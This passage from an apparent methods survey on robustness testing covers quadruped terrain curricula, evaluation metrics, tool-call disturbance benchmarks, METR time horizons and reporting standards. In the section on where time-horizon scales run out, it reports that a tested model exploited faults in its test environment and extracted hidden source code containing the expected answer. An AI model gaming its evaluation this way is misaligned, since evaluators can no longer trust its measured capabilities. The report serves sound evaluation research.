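6. Generate the levels once and run every method on the same ones. Otherwise a method may win because it happened to get easier levels.
7. Add held-out conditions that differ in kind from those in training.
8. Report the score at every level, including the nominal one.

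Most of the work is in the second, third and fourth steps, which depend on judgement.

### A difficulty scale for rough ground

The quadruped benchmark of Gilewicz and colleagues follows nearly all of these steps. It describes each piece of terrain with eight parameters. The table shows the range of each parameter, an invented level at full difficulty, and the same level at difficulty 0.25.

| Parameter | Range | Flat value | Example, d = 1 | Example, d = 0.25 |
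|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | −20° to +18° | 0° | 16° | 4° |
| Stair height | −8 to +5 cm | 0 cm | 4 cm | 1 cm |
| Stair width | 15 to 60 cm | 37.5 cm | 15 cm | 31.9 cm |
| Height of bumps | 0 to 10 cm | 0 cm | 8 cm | 2 cm |
| Spacing of bumps | 20 to 100 cm | 60 cm | 20 cm | 50 cm |
| Gap width | 0 to 6 cm | 0 cm | 4 cm | 1 cm |
| Block height | 0 to 6 cm | 0 cm | 2 cm | 0.5 cm |
| Block size | 15 to 60 cm | 37.5 cm | 60 cm | 43.1 cm |

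The benchmark rescales each parameter to run from 0 to 1, so a level is a list θ of eight numbers, plus a random seed for the exact pattern of bumps and blocks. To make a level easier, a formula moves every parameter towards its flat value:

θ_d = θ_flat + d(θ − θ_flat).

At d = 0 the ground is flat, and at d = 1 the level is unchanged. Widths and spacings have no effect when the corresponding heights are zero, so the researchers set their flat values to the middle of the range. As d decreases, gaps get narrower but stay 15 cm deep.

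All lengths are in reference units, which the benchmark scales to each robot's size. An episode counts as a success if the robot never falls and finishes at least one reference metre from its starting point.

### Fourteen curricula on five robots

The benchmark compares fourteen curricula, or ways of choosing the training levels. Besides the full curriculum, the easy levels, the random difficulties and the uniformly random levels from the earlier ablation, there are ten automatic methods:

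- PLR⊥ and SFL draw uniformly random levels and replay the ones that seem most useful for learning. SFL adapts the method of Rutherford and colleagues, which favours levels the agent solves only sometimes.
- ACCEL and its three variants start from easy levels and make small changes to those worth replaying.
- PAIRED and its three variants look for levels on which a second agent does better than the one being trained. All but one of them use a neural network to generate the levels.

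With five robots and five training runs per combination, there are 350 runs in total. The robots are all simulated. They are the W01-TEK (built at a Polish university), the Unitree Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour and Boston Dynamics' Spot.

The researchers froze each final policy and made its choice of actions deterministic. They ran it on 2,048 random levels at difficulty 0.25, on the same levels at 0.5, and on a separate draw of 2,048 levels at full difficulty. Because the first two sets differ only in difficulty, a change in score between them can't come from which levels were drawn. The researchers ran two independent sets of four episodes on each level, which also allows a cross-fitted estimate of conditional value at risk (CVaR).

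The held-out terrain consists of seven families: stairs up, stairs down, slopes up, slopes down, trenches, waves and random blocks. Each family has four strengths, with 64 levels at each strength, for 1,792 levels in total. Most of these shapes also occur in training, but mixed together and in smaller sizes. The tallest held-out upward stairs are 8 cm, compared with at most 5 cm in training, and the widest trenches are 20 cm, compared with gaps of at most 6 cm. A low score on the held-out terrain can therefore reflect an unfamiliar arrangement, a greater size, or both.

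### The leader depends on the levels

The table shows the method with the highest average success rate on each robot.

| Robot | Random levels, d = 0.25 | Held-out terrain | Random levels, d = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W01-TEK | ACCEL-grow, 91.2% | ACCEL-grow, 59.0% | Full curriculum, 43.5% |
| Go1 | ACCEL-LP, 64.0% | Full curriculum, 45.8% | Full curriculum, 19.1% |
| Go2 | Full curriculum, 34.1% | ACCEL, 33.4% | ACCEL, 4.4% |
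| Barkour | Full curriculum, 60.1% | SFL, 45.2% | Full curriculum, 5.0% |
| Spot | PAIRED+BiBC, 17.9% | PAIRED+BiBC, 23.2% | PAIRED+BiBC, at most 5% |

For Go1, Go2 and Barkour, Gilewicz and colleagues found that one method did best on random levels of difficulty 0.25 and another on held-out terrain. Choosing a method by its score on random levels would have lost 5.4 points on held-out terrain with Go1, 5.7 with Go2 and 2.4 with Barkour, though the Barkour difference is small enough to be chance. Choosing by held-out terrain would have been a much bigger mistake on Barkour, because it would have selected SFL, which solves only 31.1% of the random levels, about half as many as the full curriculum.

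Each of the five robots was tested on random levels at three difficulties and on the held-out terrain, which gives 20 comparisons. The full curriculum was either the best method or not significantly worse than the best in 13 of them, ACCEL in 11, and uniformly random training in none. These counts need some care, because a method can avoid being significantly worse just because its results vary widely between runs. On W01-TEK at difficulty 0.25, PAIRED+BiBC averaged 70.3% and counts as tied with the best method, while training on easy levels averaged 90.2% and counts as worse. PAIRED+BiBC's runs had a standard deviation of 26.4 points, so the test couldn't rule out a tie.

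The order might also change with longer training. On Go1 and Barkour, success was still rising when training stopped after a billion steps.

### Summarising a curve

To see what different summaries measure, suppose two agents each keep a pole balanced in 95% of episodes without delay. A researcher then adds up to 40 milliseconds of delay.

| Delay | d | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
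| 10 ms | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| 20 ms | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 30 ms | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 40 ms | 1 | 0.10 | 0.45 |

Retention is the share of nominal performance that remains at a given difficulty:

retention(d) = J(d)/J(0).

The area under the curve averages performance over the whole scale. With straight lines between the measured points,

area = Σ (dᵢ₊₁ − dᵢ)(Jᵢ + Jᵢ₊₁)/2.

For agent A this is 0.25 × (0.95/2 + 0.94 + 0.90 + 0.60 + 0.10/2) = 0.74.

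A capability envelope is the largest disturbance at which an agent succeeds in at least half of its attempts. Agent A's success rate falls from 0.60 at 30 milliseconds to 0.10 at 40 milliseconds, so by linear interpolation its capability envelope is 32 milliseconds, where the success rate would be 0.50.

| Summary | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Retention at 20 ms | 95% | 63% |
| Retention at 40 ms | 11% | 47% |
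| Area under the curve | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Largest delay passed in 50% of attempts | 32 ms | 35 ms |
| Largest delay passed in 90% of attempts | 20 ms | 2.5 ms |

The curves cross just after 31 milliseconds, so neither agent is better at every delay. A has the larger area because it is ahead over most of the scale, but B has the larger envelope. If the user needs success in 90% of attempts instead of 50%, A is far ahead again. The area also depends on where the researcher ends the scale, and it gives every delay equal weight. For a particular use, it is better to weight each delay by how often it occurs.

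Retention has a different weakness, since an agent can retain a large share of a poor score. On Go1, PAIRED+BiBC succeeds in 38.7% of episodes on flat ground and 24.6% at difficulty 0.25, which is a retention of 64%. Uniformly random training retains only 53% but succeeds more often at both levels (65.7% and 34.9%). Researchers should therefore report retention beside the nominal score. Retention is also meaningless for negative returns, such as those in the simulated company network, unless they first subtract a baseline like the score of random play.

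The curves also cross in real results. On W01-TEK, training on easy levels scores 93.7% on flat ground and training at random difficulties scores 91.9%. The two are almost equal at difficulty 0.25 (90.2% and 89.9%). Random difficulties then take the lead, with 83.3% against 81.8% at difficulty 0.5 and 42.2% against 37.8% at full difficulty. The gaps are small, but a benchmark that stopped at 0.25 would have ranked training on easy levels higher, even though it does worse on hard ground.

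Li, Eret and colleagues (2026) found a larger reversal with *RoboPRO*, a benchmark of household tasks for a simulated two-armed robot. The policies learn from recorded demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, but the test works the same way. The researchers trained one version of a model only on tidy scenes and another only on cluttered scenes, with 8,000 demonstrations each. On twelve tasks, the version trained on tidy scenes succeeded in 71.2% of tidy episodes and 23.8% of cluttered ones. The other version scored 66.7% and 55.4%. With 20 episodes per task and setting, the gap between the two versions on tidy scenes could be chance, but the gap on cluttered scenes is far too large for that.

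### Comparing two methods level by level

Two methods can have the same average but succeed on different levels. Gilewicz and colleagues therefore also compare each pair of methods level by level. For each method, they pool 40 episodes per level (five training runs, two sets, four episodes each). They report the share of levels on which each method has the higher success rate, the share of ties, and the average difference.

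The shares alone are misleading. If two methods were identical and had a success rate of 0.5 on every level, chance would make each of them the "winner" on about 45% of levels and leave ties on about 9%. The researchers therefore also calculate the average absolute difference, |A − B|, and compare it with a noise reference, the value that chance would produce if the two methods were equally good on every level:

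noise reference = average over levels of E|X − Y|,

where X and Y are the success rates in two independent sets of 40 attempts, each with success probability p = (A + B)/2.

At p = 0.5 the noise reference is about 0.09. If two methods have the same average success rate and differ by about 0.09 on a typical level, there is no evidence that they succeed on different levels. If they typically differ by 0.30, each probably has strengths that the other lacks, and it is worth checking which levels each one solves.

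The noise reference of 0.08 covers only chance variation in the test episodes, not variation between training runs. Suppose a method normally succeeds in 80% of episodes on a level, but one of its five runs never learns to walk. Its pooled success rate drops from 0.80 to 0.64, a difference of twice the reference, even though the method is the same. Such runs did occur, mostly on Go2. A difference above the reference therefore shows that the trained policies differ, but not necessarily that the methods do.

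### Floors, ceilings and impossible levels

A level separates methods only if some succeed and others fail. At difficulty 0.25, all fourteen methods on Spot score between 14.1% and 17.9%. On flat ground, even perfect walking would cover the required distance on only about 62% of Spot's levels, and most methods already score around 61%. Neither set of levels is much use for finding the best curriculum for Spot.

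Envelopes are limited in the same way. The benchmark measures them by increasing one feature in six equal steps while keeping everything else flat. On W01-TEK, six methods climb stairs of 5.0 cm, the top of the range, so their true limits could be quite different. An envelope of 0 means the robot already fails at the smallest step. For gaps, this happened in 42 of the 56 combinations of a method with one of the other four robots. A result at either end of the range should be marked, for example, "at least 5 cm" or "less than 1 cm".

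Low scores on hard levels are difficult to interpret because the levels may be impossible. On Go2, Barkour and Spot, no method solves more than 5.0% of full-difficulty levels. A computer can check whether a maze has a path to the goal, but there is no such check for whether a robot could walk across a piece of ground.

Gilewicz and colleagues instead count a level as solvable if any run of any method succeeded on it in the first set of episodes. They then score every method on those levels using the second set, swap the two sets and average the results. On solvable levels, the best score rises from 5.0% to 8.8% on Barkour and from 4.4% to 8.6% on Go2, but only from 43.5% to 44.4% on W01-TEK. Judging by these ratios, at least one run solved nearly all of W01-TEK's levels but only a little over half of those for Go2 and Barkour.

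This definition of "solvable" can include a level because of one lucky success in 280 attempts (70 runs of four episodes each), and it can leave out a level that a better controller could cross. The set of solvable levels can also change when someone adds a method, so researchers can't compare scores on these levels between papers that tested different methods. The scores are still useful to report beside the original ones. On Go2 and Barkour, the best methods still fail in more than 90% of episodes on levels that some run has solved, so impossible levels aren't the only reason for the low scores.

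### Parameters that interact

Testing one parameter at a time takes little compute and shows what limits a robot, but it can miss failures caused by combinations of parameters. On W01-TEK, the agent trained with the full curriculum reaches the end of the range on every feature except gaps, where it reaches 5.6 of 6 cm. But it solves only 43.5% of full-difficulty levels, in which the features occur together and are usually less extreme.

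Multiplying probabilities explains part of this. If a robot passed each of seven features in 90% of attempts, and the failures were independent, it would pass all seven together in only 48%. The features also interact physically. An 18° slope rises 32 cm per metre, and stairs with steps 5 cm high and 15 cm wide add another 33 cm. Together they make an average gradient of about 33°, steeper than any slope in the single-feature tests.

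Combining parameters can also make a level easier. The same stairs almost cancel out a 20° downward slope, so the ground has steps but is nearly flat on average, even though both parameters are as far from flat as the benchmark allows. The scale d therefore orders versions of the same level well, but two different levels with the same d can differ greatly in difficulty.

Testing every combination is impractical because eight parameters with five values each would make 390,625 levels, compared with 2,688 for the envelopes. A reasonable compromise is to test each parameter alone, then sample random combinations, as this benchmark does. If the agent does much worse on the combinations than its single-parameter results suggest, the researcher can test the most likely pairs separately.

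### Choosing a unit of severity

The difficulty scale for the terrain uses physical units, such as degrees and centimetres, which are easy to reproduce and which an engineer can compare with the conditions on a site. But equal steps in physical units rarely add equal difficulty. *RoboPRO* defines severity as the number of objects that obstruct the robot's path, and it tested scenes with no such objects and with every number from 6 to 15. Between zero and six objects, success without a collision fell by 16 percentage points for one model and 21 for another, then stayed roughly constant up to 15. Ten of the eleven levels therefore gave nearly the same result, and the test had no levels between zero and six objects, where performance dropped.

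The same difficulty level can be much easier for one agent than for another, even when the terrain is carefully scaled to each robot's size. With uniformly random training, W01-TEK succeeds in 84.5% of episodes at difficulty 0.25, while the other four robots succeed in 14.9% to 34.9%. At this difficulty, the methods rank in broadly the same order on four of the five robots, but on Spot the order is unrelated to the others or even reversed. The researchers therefore compare methods mainly within each robot.

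Testers can also base severity levels on measurements of real equipment. Suppose an engineer records 10,000 command delays on a working robot and finds that half are below 12 milliseconds, 95% are below 30 and 99.9% are below 80. Using these three values as levels makes the test reflect actual use, and the records supply the frequencies needed to calculate expected performance. The drawbacks are that someone has to own and run the robot, the numbers may not apply to another robot, and the records can't include faults that haven't happened yet.

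Researchers can also define severity by a reference agent's success rate, increasing each disturbance until a fixed, published agent succeeds in 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% of episodes. This puts delay, noise and slope on one scale and avoids wasting levels on changes that don't affect the agent's success rate. The quadruped benchmark uses a loose version of this method. Its researchers set the ranges on the W01-TEK robot so that full-difficulty levels were neither trivial nor mostly unsolvable, but those levels were mostly unsolved on the other robots.

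The scale's weakness is that it reflects the reference agent's peculiarities. PPO's score in the Atari game Freeway fell from 31 to 8 when all the cars stopped, so a scale based on that agent would rate crossing a road of stopped cars as a severe test, even though it is easy. It is probably safest to define levels in physical units, set their range from measurements where these exist, and plot the reference agent's curve on the same graph. Readers can then see how hard each level was for a familiar agent, but the levels don't depend on it.

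### Levels that become training targets

A difficulty scale can also be used to train agents. The full curriculum, the easy levels and the random difficulties all shrink their training levels with the same formula that the benchmark uses for its random test levels. Uniformly random training never shrinks a level, and this mismatch may explain part of its poor result at difficulty 0.25. It can't explain all of it, because uniformly random training also does worse than the leaders at full difficulty, where the test levels come from its own training distribution.

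Repeatedly tuning a method to the published levels is evaluation overfitting if those levels are meant to represent a broader range of tasks. Generating new levels with a fresh seed prevents an agent from memorising particular levels, but researchers can still tune their methods to the generator.

Held-out terrain is a better check, but only until researchers start training or tuning on it. The quadruped benchmark's code and levels are public, so anyone can now train agents on waves and wide trenches. Later papers that use the benchmark should state which terrain families they used in training or tuning, and report results on those families separately from results on the rest.

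## Language-model agents trained by reinforcement learning

A language model produces text piece by piece, and its developers first train it to predict text that people wrote. Many now add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the better attempts more likely. GRPO, a common algorithm for this, gives each attempt a score relative to the others in its group:

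Aᵢ = (rᵢ − the group's mean reward) / (the standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If two of eight attempts succeed and earn a reward of 1, each success gets a score of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem.

The model uses a tool by writing a call containing the tool's name and arguments. The surrounding software, known as a harness, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. A long task may take hundreds of these steps. One attempt at a task corresponds to an episode, and a released model with fixed weights is a frozen policy. The condition includes the task, the tools and the harness. A disturbance might be a misspelt request, two tools with the same name, or a server that doesn't respond.

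### Twenty-two ways to disturb a tool call

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies such disturbances to 199 tasks from five existing benchmarks: BFCL V3, API-Bank, RoTBench, ToolAlpaca and ToolEyes. Each task requires a correct tool call in a single exchange with the user. Each of the 22 types of disturbance is tied to a documented fault in real agent software or to a published study. The paper tests 21 models on the resulting 3,522 disturbed tasks. Twenty of the models have between 1.5 billion and 32 billion weights, and the other is OpenAI's o4-mini.

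The drops in the table are averages over the 21 models, in percentage points.

| Component | What changes | Types | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typing errors, or rewording of the request or of a tool's description | 4 | 3 |
| Action | An extra tool with the same name as the right one, or with a similar function | 6 | 15 |
| Reward | Misleading names and descriptions of a tool's cost or speed | 6 | 41 |
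| Transition | The first call returns an error, such as a timeout | 6 | 29 |

Average accuracy on the undisturbed tasks was about 66%, so a drop of 41 points means the models lost more than half of their successes. Under the "reward" disturbances, the models tended to pick a tool whose name suggested it was cheap or fast, even when its description listed a higher cost. The label is a little misleading, because these disturbances change the text the agent reads, not the scoring. The researchers could therefore test them on frozen policies, unlike the corrupted rewards in the control experiments.

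The drops for action and reward disturbances are inexact because the averages being compared cover different tasks. Judging by the totals, ToolEyes supplies roughly 70 of the 199 undisturbed tasks, but it has no versions with these two kinds of disturbance. This mismatch can't explain the whole drop. ToolRL, a model with 3 billion weights, scored 64% on the undisturbed tasks and 19% under the reward disturbances. Even if it solved every ToolEyes task, it must have solved about 44% of the other undisturbed tasks.

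The transition test's scoring rule is debatable. The harness replaces the first call's result with an error message, and the model gets full credit if it then calls the correct tool. That is sensible after a timeout, but after a refused login the same call would probably fail again in a real system, and a careful agent might do better to report the problem.

Larger models were generally more accurate on undisturbed tasks but not reliably more robust. Reward disturbances lowered accuracy by 43 points for the 8-billion-parameter version of LoopTool and by 51 points for the 32-billion-parameter version. Transition errors lowered it by 30 and 40 points, respectively.

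### Domain randomisation for tool use

Zhou and colleagues also tried domain randomisation. They used ToolRL's public training recipe but replaced all 4,000 clean examples with disturbed ones in one version, DR-Full, and about half of them in another, DR-Mixed. Neither version trained on transition errors, which occur only while a tool is running.

| Model | Undisturbed accuracy | Accuracy on all disturbed tasks | Reward drop | Transition drop |
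|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolRL | 63.8% | 40.4% | 45.0 | 31.5 |
| DR-Full | 64.3% | 46.3% | 33.1 | 23.1 |
| DR-Mixed | 65.8% | 46.1% | 36.4 | 23.2 |

Randomisation helped with no apparent loss of undisturbed accuracy, though it didn't reduce the drop for action disturbances. The gain on transition errors is the most interesting because the model's training hadn't included them. The researchers attribute this gain to the model continuing to make calls after an error. The original model stopped after an error without making another call 380 times in 1,194 tasks, compared with about 240 times for DR-Full. Many of the extra calls were correct, but the number of wrong calls also rose, from 428 to about 462.

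Training only on observation and action disturbances transferred less well to reward disturbances, raising accuracy under them from 18.8% to 23.0%. A training set of the same size that included reward disturbances raised it to 30.3%.

The paper compares one finished model per recipe, and its confidence intervals account only for the choice of test tasks. A second training run with the same recipe might have gained more or less than 6 points, so the improvement is promising, but it is unconfirmed whether it comes from the recipe or from chance variation between runs.

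### Task length as a difficulty scale

AgentRobustBench switches each disturbance on or off. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has a graded measure, but it grades the length of the task rather than the strength of a disturbance. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

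METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to attempt the tasks, and usually takes the geometric mean of their successful times as a task's length. The model then makes six attempts at each of more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* specifies that the curve uses the logarithm of human time, so it can take the form

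P(success on a task of length t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length. The time horizon is thus a kind of capability envelope, like the longest delay at which a cart-pole agent still succeeds half the time.

The result depends heavily on the success rate a user requires. GPT-5's horizon on METR's original tasks was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to figures from METR's report quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). The 80% horizon is thus less than a fifth as long. These two values give a β of about 0.8, and the same curve would put the 90% horizon at about 9 minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result.

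### Where the scale runs out

METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on the task suite it used until the autumn of 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that the times humans need for them are more often guessed than measured.

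Errors in the human completion times affect shorter horizons too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a plausible systematic error could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. The estimated rate of progress was much steadier, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

Results also depend on what counts as a success. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes exploited faults in the test environment. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its measured time horizon depended so much on how METR detected and treated such attempts that a single figure would have meant little.

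In November 2026, METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish now doubles about every 3.6 months. The assessment includes much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Models did poorly on the tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For example, when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

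Real work may also be harder than test-suite tasks of the same length. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites company data of this kind as evidence that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do at work. The comparison is rough, since the tasks differ and OpenAI's figures are its own estimates. But METR also notes that the tasks in its suite, unlike most jobs, are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Even within OpenAI's data, success varied greatly with the type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

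Task length doesn't measure disturbance. An agent could complete a ten-hour programming task with working tools but give up on a two-minute task when the first call times out. Longer tasks give faults more chances to occur. If an agent has a 1% chance at each step of meeting a fault it can't handle, it will get through 100 steps only about 37% of the time. But a horizon measured with reliable tools doesn't show how high that chance is, and AgentRobustBench covers only single exchanges, so neither measures how well agents recover from faults during long tasks.

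### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, reports tests of one model with two harnesses in September 2026. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward as it plays. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI built for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and compacts long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

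The rows in the table are settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores were 62.7% and 99.9%. The harness affected the score more than the reasoning effort did. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

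Both scores are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and the adapter to see what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. The adapter score matters more to someone who plans to use Astra with those features. But scores from different harnesses aren't comparable, and many news reports compared them anyway when they set Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that Sol's score came from the Standard harness and that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported in July how retained reasoning and compaction affected Sol's scores.

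### How many attempts a verdict needs

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so two attempts at the same task can end differently. An average success rate doesn't show whether the failures are spread over all tasks or concentrated on a few. METR found that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every attempt on about a third of the tasks, failed in every attempt on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

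Two other measures show the difference. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. The table compares two invented agents with the same average.

| Agent | Average success | At least one success in six | Six successes in six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every task half the time | 50% | 98% | 2% |
| Always solves a third, never solves a third, solves the rest half the time | 50% | 66% | 34% |

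A programmer who can run an agent several times and keep an attempt that passes the tests would prefer the first agent. A company that needs the same task done correctly every day would prefer the second, if that agent always solves its task.

Too few attempts can also make a hard problem look impossible. In *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) re-examined a claim by Yulin Chen, He and Zhao that some problems are "unlearnable", meaning that a model occasionally solves them but barely improves at them in training. Chakma and colleagues used GRPO to train a small language model on 1,023 mathematics problems, with five random seeds and eight attempts per problem.

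The model did improve on the supposedly unlearnable problems, at about a third of the rate for the learnable ones. A bigger difficulty was deciding which problems belonged in the group. The original method excluded any problem on which the model had earned no reward in a training run, in effect treating it as unsolvable. Of the 218 problems excluded for this reason, the model solved 116 at least once in 128 attempts.

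The remaining labels depended on whether a problem's observed success rate was at most 10%, which with eight attempts means no successes. A problem with a true success rate of 20% then has a 17% chance of being labeled hard, and one with a true rate of 5% has a 34% chance of not being labeled hard.

Chakma and colleagues measured how well two separate evaluations of the same model would agree on which problems are hard. They divided the number of problems labelled hard in both evaluations by the number labelled hard in at least one.

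| Attempts per problem | Expected agreement |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.73 |
| about 40 | 0.80 |
| 242 (projected) | 0.90 |
| 2,111 (projected) | 0.95 |

The numbers apply to this model, these problems and this threshold. Agreement improves slowly because many problems lie close to the 10% threshold, where one extra success changes the label. The researchers predicted a value of 0.81 for 40 attempts before running the test, and measured 0.85, which was within the expected range.

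Combining several noisy labels made the result less reliable. From the same 292 candidates, the original rule for combining the five training runs selected 74 problems, and an equally simple rule selected 228. Pooling the attempts before labeling worked better. With 128 attempts per problem, agreement was 0.88 when each label was based on all the attempts, and 0.79 when a problem had to count as hard in each of four batches of 32.

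Most of the disagreement between training runs also had little to do with training. Testing one fixed model twice, with 32 attempts per problem each time, reproduced about 81% of the disagreement. Reveron-Fonseca's yes-or-no verdicts on small grid-world agents were unstable for much the same reason. But unstable labels don't necessarily harm training. When Chakma and colleagues trained models on two quite different selections of problems, the models' accuracy differed by less than a point, though the experiment was too small to rule out an effect of that size.

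### One training run per model

Several lessons from control tasks apply directly to language-model agents. A score under clean conditions is weak evidence of how an agent will perform when its tools break, an average can hide which tasks fail, and a change in the surrounding software can affect results more than a change in the agent. Difficulty scales are harder to transfer. Engineers can measure delay or slope in physical units, but they have no comparable unit for how misleading a tool's description is, and the time a person needs to complete a task doesn't measure that.

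The largest difference is in how often training can be repeated. A researcher can train a cart-pole agent a hundred times, and Chakma and colleagues could train their small, half-billion-weight model five times for each setting. Developers rarely repeat the training of a frontier model because each run is so expensive. Outsiders can usually test only the finished model, often briefly. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release and tested it on five tasks.

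Outside testers can therefore measure how much results vary between attempts, but they can't tell how much results would vary between training runs, however many attempts they make with the agent from a single run.

This matters little to someone who wants to use that model, since every user gets the same weights. It matters much more when a developer credits a new training method for the model's robustness, because another run of the same method might have produced a less robust model.

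## What a report should contain

Readers of a research paper can usually judge only the results that the researchers chose to publish.

### Eleven items and the mistakes they prevent

A paper that claims robustness for a deep reinforcement learning agent should contain the following items.

| Item | What to publish | False inference it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Intended conditions of use | The settings that the claim covers and, if known, how often each occurs | A result from one scenario holds for the whole task |
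| Nominal score | The mean with its 95% interval, the numbers of runs and episodes, and the time limit | Scores from different versions of a task are comparable |
| Results by difficulty level | The frozen policy's score at every level, including the nominal one | A high nominal score means the agent can cope with harder conditions |
| Held-out results | Scores in conditions that differ in kind from those used in training and tuning | Success within the training range shows general robustness |
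| Every run's score | One point per training run, including failed runs | A narrow confidence interval means that training is reliable |
| Tail measure | A low percentile of the runs, and CVaR over levels | A good average rules out serious failures |
| Failure descriptions | What the agent did when it failed, with the seeds needed to replay it | All failures do the same harm |
| Ablations under hard conditions | Scores without each main component, at the levels the claim covers | The new component made the agent robust |
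| Tuning budget | The number of settings tried for each method, and the environments used to choose among them | A better-tuned method is a better method |
| Simple baselines | Scores of a random policy and a hand-designed rule | A high score shows that the task needs a learned policy |
| Raw data | The score of every episode, with its run and level, and the code | The researchers' summary is the only reasonable one |

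The conditions in which an agent is meant to operate determine what the other items in the report should cover. Even a paper about controlling a single intersection needs results for rush hours and faulty sensors.

*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) is a good example of how to report training runs. It trained every variant of its method on the same 50 seeds and reported intervals for the differences between variants. It also gave an interval for the chance that a new training run would reach the second phase of the task in most test episodes. For a variant that did so in all 50 runs, the interval was 92.9% to 100%.

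A report should describe how agents fail, because equally low scores can come from very different behaviour. When Patterson and colleagues trained DQN agents on Cliff World, a grid with a cliff along the way to the goal, some agents got stuck in a corner in every episode, while others learned to jump off the cliff. Jumping off would be much worse for a physical robot, and the two failures would probably need different fixes.

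Patterson and colleagues also warn against dropping a crashed run or replacing it with a run from a new seed. If poor learning caused the crash, they suggest recording a very low score for that run.

To make tuning fair, they recommend, at a minimum, trying the same number of settings for every method. If the baseline has one hyperparameter and the new method has two, six values of the baseline's hyperparameter can be matched with six combinations of the new method's two. Researchers should then score the chosen settings again on new seeds.

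Simple baselines show whether a score is good. One of the researchers recalls submitting a paper that compared an agent for the card game hearts with human players and the best search program. A reviewer asked for results against a random player, and the researcher found that adding them improved the paper. A baseline can also overturn a claim, as when Jayawardana and colleagues found that a fixed-time controller beat four learned ones at Salt Lake City's intersections.

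### A published comparison, run again

The paper that introduced SAC compared it with an older algorithm, DDPG. Patterson and colleagues tried to reproduce that comparison on HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot, with 30 training runs instead of the original five. When they followed the paper's description, SAC's average was lower than the published one, and its runs varied more.

They then found details in the code that the paper had left out, including 10,000 random actions at the start of training. Adding the random actions brought SAC's average close to the published value, but the runs still varied more than in the paper. The researchers matched the paper most closely when they kept only the best 5 of their 30 runs. They consider this bad practice and tried it only because an earlier study had found such selection in related code. The match doesn't show that SAC's developers selected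 their runs.

DDPG was also at a disadvantage in the original paper. Its results improved a lot with better settings, and when neither algorithm had the random period, it was competitive with SAC and probably better. Readers couldn't have worked this out from the original paper's graph, but they might well have if the paper had included every run's score, the number of settings tried for DDPG and a full description of the training procedure.

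### Dividing a test budget

A researcher with a fixed number of test episodes has to divide them among training runs, levels and repeated attempts. Here a level means one sampled condition, such as one maze or one piece of terrain. Suppose that R trained policies each play E episodes on each of L levels, drawn at random from the family that the claim covers. Each score is then a sum:

score = overall mean + run effect + level effect + interaction + episode noise.

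The run effect is how much better or worse one policy is than the average policy. The level effect is how easy the level is, and the interaction is how unusually well or badly a policy does on that particular level. Averaging shrinks each source of variation by the number of independent draws of it in the experiment:

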